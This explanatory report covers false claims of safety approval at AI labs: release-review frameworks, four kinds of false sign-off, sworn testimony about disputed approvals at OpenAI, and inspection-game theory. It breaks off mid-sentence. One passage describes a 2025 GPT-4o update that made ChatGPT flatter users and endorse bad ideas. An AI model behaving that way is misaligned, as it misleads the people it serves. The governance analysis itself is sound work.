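# False claims of safety approval inside AI labs, and how to design sign-offs that resist them

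## What a safety sign-off is and four ways it can be false

A safety sign-off is a recorded decision by a named person or body that a new AI model may be released to users. Companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. People inside the company then judge whether the protections around the model are good enough. Most of those who act on that judgment never see the tests. They go ahead with the launch once someone tells them the model has passed.

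A safety sign-off system depends on people accurately reporting what the reviewers decided. If a senior person tells colleagues that the reviewers approved a model when they did not, or that the model needs no review, the launch can go ahead as if it had been approved. The people who could correct the false claim may not hear of it until customers are using the product. Disputed testimony and press reports about approvals at OpenAI drew public attention to the problem. Surgery and spaceflight have long faced it too, because surgeons and launch engineers also rely on other people's word that checks were done.

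### From a trained model to a released one

Training produces a model's weights, a very large file of numbers that the company's staff can run on its own computers before any customer can. The next steps depend on the company's frontier safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and who decides on release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fairly complete example. When OpenAI published a second framework in May 2026 to address new legal requirements, it still called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

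Every model that the policy covers first goes through automated evaluations, which measure how close it comes to levels of ability that OpenAI has set in advance. One such level for biological weapons is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The testers try to find the most that an attacker could get out of the model, so they use a version that almost never refuses a request and give it the best software tools available. OpenAI treats even that result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the results are inconclusive, the reviewers can ask for slower and more expensive work, such as trials with human experts or outside evaluators.

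When a model crosses one of the levels, or looks likely to, engineers build safeguards. They may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run monitoring software that blocks such requests, or restrict who gets access. A second document, the Safeguards Report, describes the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, how well those protections work, and how much risk remains.

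Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The panel can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose other conditions. It also decides whether the policy covers a model when that is unclear. But the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on release and may do so without the panel's participation. A board committee can ask for information about the decision, and the board can reverse it if necessary.

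Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the work differently. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, in-house experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models every three to six months, with extra analyses when a release is significantly more capable than its predecessors. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and send their decision, the report and the colleagues' comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a say in who sits on the board.

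In the last, technical step, engineers load the model onto the servers that answer customers and change the settings that control who can reach it, often in stages. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 to a limited set of organizations first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers due to follow within days, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). These audiences carry different risks, and permission to serve one does not cover the next. At launch, a company usually also publishes a system card, a long document on the model's abilities, test results and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a section on how the company reached its release decision.

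A *safety gate* is a point in a process like these that a model may not pass until a named body has reviewed it. The *sign-off* is the recorded decision that lets the model through. In conversation, people at OpenAI could use "sign-off" to mean either the panel's recommendation or the chief executive's go-ahead. Because the chief executive may act without the panel, a release can comply with the company's policy even if the panel never recommended it, but a statement that the panel had recommended it would still be false.

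A sign-off also applies only to one version of a model, for one set of users, with certain safeguards switched on, whether or not anyone writes those limits down. Under OpenAI's policy, old reports may no longer apply if the company lets customers retrain a model, publishes its weights or adds significant features. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal document of May 2026, also commits the company to recording why the remaining risk is acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might stop holding. People in a busy company tend to pass on an approval as "Safety approved it", which leaves out both the limits and the reasoning.

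### What each person knows only by being told

The product lead, who is responsible for getting the model to customers, knows the launch date and planned features firsthand but relies on the safety team for test results. The safety team knows all its results, including the unfavorable ones, but relies on the product side to learn which version will ship, to whom, and with which safeguards on. If the version changes after testing and nobody tells the safety team, it will keep vouching for a version that isn't the one being shipped.

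Lawyers know what the law and the company's contracts require, but they rely on engineers to describe the model. A lawyer's opinion that no law requires a review can be mistaken for a ruling that the company's own policy requires none. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the policy requires a review when that is in doubt.

The chief executive typically sees reports and recommendations, but has not run the tests or attended the panel's discussion. Board members are further removed, since much of what they know about a release comes from the executives they oversee. The engineer who changes the access settings may have only a message that the approval is in place, and the public sees the system card. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which compares system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, warns that even a candid one can leave its readers with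 "a summary of institutional judgement with only partial traceability to the decision record".

So nearly everyone in the chain takes some part of the approval on trust. This is unavoidable in a large organization and usually harmless, but it means one wrong sentence from a trusted person can let the work go ahead.

### Four kinds of false sign-off

An *invented approval* is a claim that a reviewer approved something they had not approved. Suppose a panel clears a chatbot for two hundred testers. At the launch meeting, the head of product announces that the panel has cleared it for the general public, which the panel has never discussed. The claim is easy to believe because the panel did approve a smaller release.

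A *false exemption* is a claim that someone decided no review was needed, when that person made no such decision. For example, a manager writes to the release engineers that the head of testing considers a new coding tool a minor update that the safety policy doesn't cover, but the head of testing has never heard of the tool.

An *unperformed check* is a real signature or tick for a check that the signer did only partly or not at all. For example, a tester who has to read five hundred of a model's answers to questions about poisons might read sixty, find nothing wrong, and tick the box for all five hundred. The sign-off is hers and the model may well be harmless, but the record is false because she didn't read the other 440 answers.

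A *withheld objection* occurs when someone reports a real approval to their superiors but leaves out the objections to it. For example, a panel votes four to one for release, and the dissenter writes a page explaining that the monitoring software misses dangerous requests in Portuguese. The chair's note to the chief executive reads "Panel approves", which is true but omits the objection.

These cases go wrong in different ways, so different checks would expose them. Invented approvals and false exemptions are false statements about a decision, so a colleague can test them by asking the supposed decision-maker. The false exemption is probably harder to notice, because reviewers have no reason to ask why a model has not reached them unless they were expecting it.

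Asking is much less effective against an unperformed check, which is a false record of work, because the tester who ticked the box will presumably say that she read the answers. Somebody has to repeat part of the work or watch it being done. When an objection is withheld, the approval is real but incomplete, and panel members asked whether they approved will truthfully say yes. The chief executive would have to ask whether anyone disagreed, or receive the dissent automatically. A company that guards against only one of these failures, for example by requiring the panel's signature on every release, may remain exposed to the others.

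### False statements and lies

A lie is usually understood as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. A statement about an approval can be false without meeting either condition, most simply through a misunderstanding. For example, a reviewer says in a corridor that a plan "looks fine", meaning that it is worth developing, and the product lead takes this for the sign-off and tells the team that the plan has been approved.

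Information also goes out of date, sometimes within days. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) reports that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework, in Astra, which was still unreleased. The company had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and evaluations from "over the past few days". A manager who repeated a milder assessment from July in good faith on August 7 would have given colleagues false information.

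The scope of a sign-off can also be ambiguous, so that two honest people read the same rule or approval differently. In a 2024 account on its website, Anthropic (2026) lists several small lapses from its first year under its safety policy. The company finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended, and it later rewrote the policy's unclear definition of that interval. It also changed one of its tests when the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. One employee could have honestly said that the company had followed its policy to the letter, while another could have honestly disagreed. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

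Larger errors can happen without anyone alleging deceit. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and has since corrected it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters that should block help with biological weapons were not running on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the usual records held no trace of the problem. Anthropic had not considered those platforms as a source of risk in the February report. It now rates the risk its models posed at the time as low, not "very low" as it first published, and its later search of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse. The episode fits none of the four kinds well, because nobody appears to have claimed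 that those platforms were checked.

People in a dispute over a false sign-off often disagree about intent. One person says the speaker knew there was no approval, while the speaker says it was a misunderstanding or remembers the conversation differently. Settling this requires evidence of what the speaker knew at the time, which may not exist. In this report, the terms "invented approval" and "false exemption" therefore apply whether or not the speaker knew the statement was false.

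A model released on a mistaken claim of safety approval has had no more review than one released on a lie. But intent matters for assigning blame and deciding whether to trust the person again. It also matters somewhat for designing the sign-off, because a liar, unlike a confused colleague, will look for a way around the procedure. Requiring engineers to see the reviewers' own record before any release would catch many false claims of both kinds, without anyone having to prove bad faith first.

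The evidence on how sign-offs fail is uneven, and only part of it comes from AI companies. Sworn testimony and reporting can establish what particular people say happened at OpenAI and where their accounts conflict, but a few disputed episodes can't show how common such episodes are. Theory can identify when a listener has good reason to believe someone who gains from being believed. Investigators of the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle accidents had enough documents and witnesses to trace how warnings got lost on their way up the hierarchy, but investigators seldom study launches that don't end in disaster. In hospitals, researchers have watched operations and compared what staff did with what the checklist recorded, which lets them measure how often checks weren't done. Experiments can isolate a cause, but usually with small stakes and participants who will never meet again. Researchers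 can use surveys to find people who kept an objection to themselves, if those people are willing to admit it. Company policies and laws are direct evidence of what AI developers have promised or must do, but much weaker evidence of what happens just before a launch.

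## Testimony and reporting about approvals at OpenAI

Most of the public evidence about disputed safety approvals at an AI company comes from Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, accused them of abandoning the charitable purpose for which he had donated about $38 million. To show that Altman could not be trusted, Musk's lawyers asked former executives and directors under oath why OpenAI's board had fired him in November 2023, a few days before he returned. Several answers concerned safety approvals.

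In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of the depositions, the sworn interviews that lawyers conduct before a trial. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) published extracts. In one, a lawyer read out six incidents to Tasha McCauley, a former director, and asked whether each had contributed to Altman's firing, and she said yes each time. Three of the incidents involved the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), the joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed risky releases in the GPT-4 period. Allegedly, Altman said that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, he did not tell the directors about a test in India that the DSB had not reviewed, and he said that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from DSB review.

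The lawyer worded these questions, including the terms "misrepresentation" and "failure to disclose", and McCauley accepted those terms. Her answers are good evidence of what she and her colleagues believed when they fired Altman, weaker evidence of what he had said, and weaker still of what he knew when he said it.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Altman had proposed a body of this kind in October 2015, two months before OpenAI's founding. He suggested to Musk by email that the two of them start a Safety Board and perhaps add three members over the following year. He called it the "second key" for releases, according to an exhibit that The Verge (2026) described. A second key prevents the people who want to ship a product from releasing it alone.

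The DSB had that role for GPT-4 releases by both Microsoft and OpenAI. Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, said in a deposition that nobody has a clear-cut way to test an AI model for safety, and described the DSB's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) summarized the deposition as the jury watched it. A genuine DSB approval therefore meant that a group of people had examined a release with rather improvised methods, and the disputes are about whether they had examined it at all.

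OpenAI's directors were badly placed to check claims about approvals. Toner learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. She testified that she was not surprised because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said the board "voiced extreme concern" about that launch, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness, but Toner, who has no such tie, gave a similar account.

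### Three enhancements to GPT-4

In December 2022, before GPT-4 was released, Altman reportedly told the board that the DSB had approved three enhancements to the model. Toner asked for the documents and, according to press accounts, found that the DSB had approved only one.

If those accounts are right, Altman told the board about one real approval and two invented ones, and the real one would have made the others easier to believe. McCauley confirmed in a sworn deposition that the statement was a factor in the firing, but the extracts do not cover Toner's search or its results.

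Much about this episode remains unknown, including Altman's exact words. He may have known that the DSB had not approved two of the enhancements, or he may have misread a list, repeated what a subordinate told him, or mistaken a favorable discussion for a decision. Toner could test the claim from the paperwork alone, without settling any of this.

### Microsoft's test in India

The India episode also happened before OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had reviewed it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think the test itself had been very dangerous, but she worried about the precedent, because companies would need reliable review procedures by the time their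 models became more powerful.

McCauley learned of "the breach" in India by chance, according to an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. As she was leaving a board meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about it. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the reporters that the missing review "was kind of completely ignored".

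In June 2024 a Microsoft spokesman told The New York Times that the tests in India had not used any OpenAI model. The company then looked further and corrected itself. Bing had run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and the DSB had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later. At the trial, Microsoft's lawyers mostly tried to distance the company from the events. Robertson and colleagues noted that they kept asking witnesses to confirm that Microsoft had not been present at the events they described. That may be a fair answer to questions about Altman's conduct toward his board, but Microsoft ran the test in India.

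Microsoft ran the India test without the DSB's prior approval, and OpenAI's chief executive did not tell the people who oversaw the company. No one appears to have claimed that the DSB had approved the test in advance, so this was neither an invented approval nor a false exemption. A rule that every approval must be documented would not have helped McCauley much, because there was no approval for her to ask about. She would have needed a list of launches to compare with the list of reviews.

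### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

The best-documented claim concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster model that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer when the model was announced, testified in a video deposition shown to the jury on May 6, 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had determined that the model did not need to go through the DSB. The Verge (2026) reported that when a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No."

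Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman* (2026) quotes her as saying that what Kwon told her and what Altman had told her were "not the same thing". According to AI Directory's summary of her testimony, she then made sure the model went through the DSB anyway.

On her account this was a false exemption, and she handled it about as well as anyone could. Altman had attributed the decision to a department whose head she could reach, so she asked the department head. When the two men's accounts differed, she sent the model to the reviewers without trying to settle who was right about the legal position, which made the disagreement harmless for that release.

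Murati knows firsthand what Altman and Kwon each told her, but she was not present for any earlier conversation between them. Altman could have misunderstood Kwon, heard something from another lawyer, or mistaken an opinion about the law for a ruling on company policy. No witness is reported to have said that any of this happened, but Murati's testimony that the statement was false does not rule it out. A direct account from Kwon of what he told Altman would carry more weight than Murati's report of it.

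Some accounts given in and around the courtroom were less careful than hers. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra. His claim conflicts with Murati's statement that the model did go through one. When Molo put his version to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert witness on nonprofit governance, Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming that Molo would prove the facts, and Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour. A press report that SarkariForms reproduced was less accurate still. It said McCauley had described the supposed legal exemption as covering a launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India, but the extracts from her deposition treat India and GPT-4 Turbo as separate incidents.

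### What Sutskever knew, and how

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, included the GPT-4 Turbo episode in the memo that helped persuade the rest of the board to fire Altman. His deposition of October 1, 2025 shows in unusual detail how an allegation of a false claim can pass through an organization.

The independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting material, probably through Adam D'Angelo, who was one of them. Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo and sent it to them in a form that would disappear after reading. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". On the first page, Sutskever wrote that Altman showed a consistent pattern of lying. Fortune (2026) reported that he confirmed at the trial that he had written this.

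One section of the memo had the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, questioned Sutskever about it. He confirmed that all the screenshots in the section came from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon about the matter. When Eddy asked whether Kwon had in fact been disturbed by his discussions with Altman, Sutskever said he had got the information from Murati and believed it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB.

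Eddy then asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. Sutskever said he thought he knew at the time, but realized in hindsight that he hadn't. When she asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said he had not, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He still considered secondhand knowledge useful as "an invitation for further investigation".

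Very little investigation had followed. The memo included an allegation about why Altman had left his previous job at Y Combinator, a startup incubator. Sutskever had heard it from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he did not check with Lightcap. He also repeated a claim about the earlier career of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and it had not occurred to him to ask Brockman about it. The memo suggested several people the directors might want to interview, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up, and he recalled no discussion among the directors of doing so. He said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

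Eddy was working for the defendants, who stood to benefit if the memo looked poorly supported, but her questions also exposed a real weakness in the evidence. McCauley, asked about the supposed legal exemption, said that the directors "saw screenshots to that effect". Sutskever had given the directors screenshots, which he had received from Murati. So although Murati, Sutskever and McCauley all spoke about GPT-4 Turbo under oath, their accounts seem to rest on Murati's conversations and files, and the other two could not have noticed if she had misunderstood something.

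The people who accused Altman of misreporting a colleague's decision had thus relied on a colleague's report themselves. Sutskever was already receptive to it, since by his own account he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and was waiting for a board that was not obviously friendly to Altman. The report could still be true. Murati had at least gone to Kwon, while Sutskever had not and, as far as he knew, no other director had either.

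### Two disputes about what others had agreed to

Farrow and Marantz describe two more episodes at OpenAI in which someone else's consent was the central issue, and thezvi quotes both passages. Neither episode concerns a model release.

In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman wanted five to seven trillion dollars of investment for a chip venture. Many OpenAI employees learned of the plan from the newspaper. Altman said at an internal meeting that the company's safety teams had been "looped in". Jan Leike, who led the team working on how to control much more capable AI systems, messaged him, urging him not to suggest falsely that the safety teams had approved the effort.

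The phrase "looped in" can mean that someone forwarded the safety teams an email or that the teams took part in the decision, and an audience worried about safety will tend to assume the more reassuring meaning. Altman's sentence could have been literally true and still led employees to believe in an approval that Leike said did not exist. Unlike the directors in 2022, Leike knew his own team's position, so he could object without seeing anyone else's documents.

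The other, older dispute is over how a board vote was recorded. When OpenAI was creating its "capped-profit" company, in which investors could earn returns up to a limit, director Holden Karnofsky objected that the plan severely undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time, he voted against it. An attorney for the board reportedly warned that a dissent "might be a flag to investigate further" the legitimacy of the new structure. The minutes record his vote as an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI responded that several employees recall him abstaining, and gave the reporters the minutes.

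The minutes do little to settle the matter because the dispute is over their accuracy, not their contents. Better evidence comes from the employees' recollections, which support OpenAI, and the contemporaneous notes, which support the other side. The board did adopt the plan, but if the notes are right, this was a withheld objection, because the minutes do not show that a director voted no.

### Altman's answers and the 2024 investigation

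Altman testified on May 12, 2026. Molo began his cross-examination by asking whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, and Altman answered that he had heard people say so. He also said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Asked whether he knew that McCauley had accused him of creating a culture of lying, he said he had not heard her testimony, Futurism reported.

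These answers are general, and reporters did not record him responding specifically about the three enhancements, the India test or GPT-4 Turbo. The trial was about OpenAI's charitable purpose, so he may have had no reason to address them unprompted. His lawyers later objected to the cross-examination in a legal brief, and the judge had stopped Molo from bringing up the New Yorker article, as Tech Brew reported.

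Murati's conduct complicates her testimony. Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that she supplied much of the material against Altman, then worked to bring him back within days of his firing and was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding his return. Toner harshly criticized this, saying Murati had been "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" without realizing "that she was the wind".

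Murati explained it differently. She testified that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive, and that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She thought they had not followed a process that anyone could trust. She called her criticism of Altman "completely management related". Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that Murati worried he told one person one thing and another the opposite, and that she answered "Not always" when a lawyer asked if he had been candid with her by the fall of 2023.

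Murati's support for Altman in 2023 is compatible with her account of GPT-4 Turbo, because she could have believed both that he misreported a legal opinion and that firing him in a weekend would wreck the company. Sutskever also signed the letter for Altman's return because he feared OpenAI's destruction. Murati's support for Altman also makes it less likely that she invented the account to get rid of him. She now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, but her complaints predate both that company and the lawsuit. In September 2022 she wrote a list of complaints, apparently sent to Altman himself, which asked him to raise his concerns with her directly because "I don't want to find out from others".

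OpenAI's main institutional response was an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. A committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, commissioned it after Altman's return, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the previous board fired Altman because its relationship with him had broken down and it no longer trusted him. It also found that concerns about product safety or security had not led to the decision, and that his conduct did not require his removal.

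The finding that product safety was not the reason for the firing looks inconsistent with McCauley's list, half of which concerns safety reviews, but the two may be compatible. Toner testified that a pattern of behavior involving "honesty and candor" led to the firing, rather than any single act. The directors could have thought GPT-4 Turbo was safe and still lost confidence in a chief executive who they believed had misreported how it was cleared. The finding would then be accurate, but it would not settle whether his statements about the DSB were true.

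OpenAI has never published a full report that would answer that question. Farrow and Marantz found that many current and former employees were shocked by the lack of disclosure. Altman told Farrow and Marantz he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings, but an unnamed person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial, partly because Altman had earlier proposed him for the board. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but he had been too far removed from the process to judge its integrity.

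### The verdict of May 2026

On May 18, 2026, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. A three-year limit applied to his claims, Fortune (2026) reported, and the jury did not rule on their merits. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case, according to DW. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

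The court never had to decide whether Altman misreported approvals, so the verdict is not evidence either way. When the judge allowed the case to go to trial in January, the claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman were breach of charitable trust, two kinds of fraud and unjust enrichment (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The fraud claims concerned what Musk had been promised as a donor. By the time of the verdict, only the trust and enrichment claims were left for the jury. A ruling on those could have depended partly on whom the jurors believed, but because of the time limit they did not have to settle that. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also did not decide on OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself behaved improperly, or on Microsoft's role.

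ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that the judge had told the lawyers early on that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". The DSB episodes therefore came in as evidence of character, and neither side had much need to call the reviewers, produce the DSB's decisions or establish what Kwon had told Altman. An inquiry into the approvals would have started with those steps.

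### Real reviews done in a hurry

Two later OpenAI launches drew criticism, although nobody seriously disputes that each was reviewed. The company released GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that staff had rushed the tests for the most serious risks in about a week to meet the launch date, and that the company had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners on safety.

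On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse bad ideas. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In early May, OpenAI wrote that the standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, but some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. Its launch checks included no specific test for excessive agreeableness, and it gave more weight to the favorable numbers than to the testers' unease. The company called this the wrong decision and promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for stopping a launch.

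If Toner had asked for the paperwork on either release, she would presumably have found it in order. The approvals were genuine, but the testers had too little time or their doubts were given too little weight. In April 2025, those doubts reached the people who decided on the release. A company could therefore prevent all false claims of approval and still release a model like that one.

### How these cases came to light

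In each dispute over approvals, someone happened to be in a position to notice. Toner could demand documents because she was a director. Murati was senior enough to question the general counsel and to send a model to the DSB against the chief executive's stated view. Leike heard a claim about his own team. McCauley depended on an employee willing to stop her after a meeting. An engineer who received the same assurance from Altman about GPT-4 Turbo would have had much less standing to call Kwon, and probably less inclination.

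The public then learned most of the details because Musk, a very rich former co-founder, sued, and his lawyers could compel people to testify. Nothing similar seems to have happened at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. No allegation against any of them in 2025 or 2026 is comparably documented, with a named executive, a named reviewer and sworn evidence that the reviewer had decided something else. This is weak evidence about whether OpenAI is worse than the others. Campbell, a witness called by Musk's side, conceded in cross-examination that OpenAI's approach to safety was in her "speculative opinion" better than that of xAI, Musk's company.

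The testimony is therefore good evidence that senior people at a leading AI company can be wrong about what its reviewers decided, and that asking the right person one question can correct the mistake. It cannot show how often this happens, because when nobody checks a claim, there is no conflicting account and there are no screenshots. If Murati had taken Altman at his word, GPT-4 Turbo would, by her account, have skipped the DSB, and she would have had nothing to pass on to Sutskever.

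## Theory: when a claim of approval can be believed

Someone who hears that reviewers have approved an AI model has to decide how much to trust the claim and whether to spend time checking it. Three simple models from economics and reliability engineering help with those decisions. The numbers used in them are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often claims of approval at AI companies are false.

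### How much a bare claim is worth

Suppose that in 70 of 100 launches, reviewers have approved the model by the time of the launch meeting. A leader who has approval always says so, and a leader who lacks it claims to have it with probability f. If f is 0.1, leaders make 70 true claims and 3 false ones, so a claim is true 96% of the time. If f is 0.5, there are 15 false claims and the figure falls to 82%. If f is 1, leaders claim approval at every launch and 70% of the claims are true, which is the same as the share of launches with approval, so a claim gives the listener no information.

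In general, if approval exists with probability q, the probability that a claim of approval is true is

q / (q + (1 − q)f).

When approvals are common, a good track record is therefore weak evidence of honesty. If reviewers approve nineteen models in twenty on time, a leader who says "approved" without asking them will be right 95% of the time. But in a rushed quarter, if only three models in ten have their approval by the launch meeting and f is 0.5, fewer than half of the claims will be true.

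Claims of exemption deserve more suspicion than claims of approval because, for exemptions, q is the share of models that need no review, which is probably small. If that share is one in ten, and leaders falsely claim an exemption for one in ten of the models that do need review, almost half of the claimed exemptions are false. So Mira Murati had good reason to check the alleged exemption for GPT-4 Turbo even if she thought Altman was usually truthful.

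The formula treats f as fixed, but leaders choose whether to make a false claim. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that cheap talk conveys nothing when the speaker wants the listener to do the same thing whatever the truth is. A leader who wants every model launched, approved or not, is in that position. For that leader f is 1, so a sensible listener ignores the claim.

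Cheap talk is more useful when the speaker and listener want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which founded this literature, models a speaker who knows a number that the listener doesn't, where the two disagree somewhat about what to do with it. The speaker reports only a range that contains the number, and the reports can be more precise the closer their preferences are.

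An example from Wolitzky's lecture shows why the listener can't always believe exact reports. Suppose a model's readiness is 0, ¼, ½ or ¾, and the listener wants the scale of the release to match it. The speaker always wants a release 3/16 larger than that. If the listener believed every report, a speaker who knew that readiness was 0 would report ¼, because a release of ¼ is 1/16 away from what the speaker wants and a release of 0 is 3/16 away. A cruder report, "lower half" or "upper half", can still be honest if ¼ and ¾ are common enough compared with 0 and ½.

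Leaders may also tell the truth because they dislike lying or because the listener can verify what they say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure, where people can withhold information but cannot lie about it, as the other. A company moves toward verifiable disclosure if it accepts a claim of approval only together with the reviewers' own record. A leader without an approval then has no record to show, and colleagues can infer that the reviewers did not approve.

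### When it pays to check

Checking takes time, and most checks find nothing wrong. Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game, in which one player may break a rule, another may check, and each has to guess what the other will do. This work began in the 1960s with arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

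In a version for approvals, a leader who lacks approval gains G by falsely claiming to have it if nobody checks, and loses L if a colleague does. Checking takes the colleague effort c and prevents harm H if the claim is false. The colleague checks with probability p, and a share m of approval claims is false.

On average, a false claim earns the leader (1 − p)G − pL, which is zero when p = G/(G + L). Every leader without an approval gains by claiming one if colleagues check less often than that, and loses if they check more often. The colleague's average gain from checking is mH − c, which is zero when m = c/H. If false claims are rarer than that, the colleague does better not to check.

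The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which colleagues check a share G/(G + L) of claims and a share c/H of claims is false. If colleagues checked every claim, leaders would stop making false ones and the checks would be wasted. But leaders would make false claims freely if nobody checked, and checking would then become worthwhile.

With G = 10, colleagues check 20% of claims if L is 40, but 83% if L is 2. With H = 20, cutting the effort of a check from 1 to 0.1 cuts false claims from 5% to 0.5%. An effort of 1 might mean tracking down the panel's members on launch day, and an effort of 0.1 might mean opening a page where the panel posts its decisions.

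The penalty L has no lasting effect on how often leaders misstate approvals, only on how often colleagues need to check. Suppose the company raises L from 2 to 40. Leaders become more careful at first, so colleagues find fewer false claims and check less, until leaders benefit from misstating approvals again. The share of false claims returns to 5%, with far fewer checks. Reducing the burden of a check does have a lasting effect. Once that burden falls to 0.1, checking is worthwhile whenever more than 0.5% of claims are false, so false claims can't stay above that level for long.

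Tsebelis (1990) made this argument about criminals and the police in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, concluding that a government that wants less crime has to change the police's payoffs. The older economic view, which goes back to Gary Becker in 1968, was that very high penalties could make up for rare detection.

People in laboratory experiments behave less strategically than this. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 participants in Leipzig play an inspection game for thirty rounds. Some could steal money from one another, and others could pay to inspect them and earn a reward for each theft they found. The payoffs happened to have the same ratios as those in the example above, so theory predicted inspection rates of 83% under the low penalty and 20% under the high one, with a theft rate of 50% under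 both.

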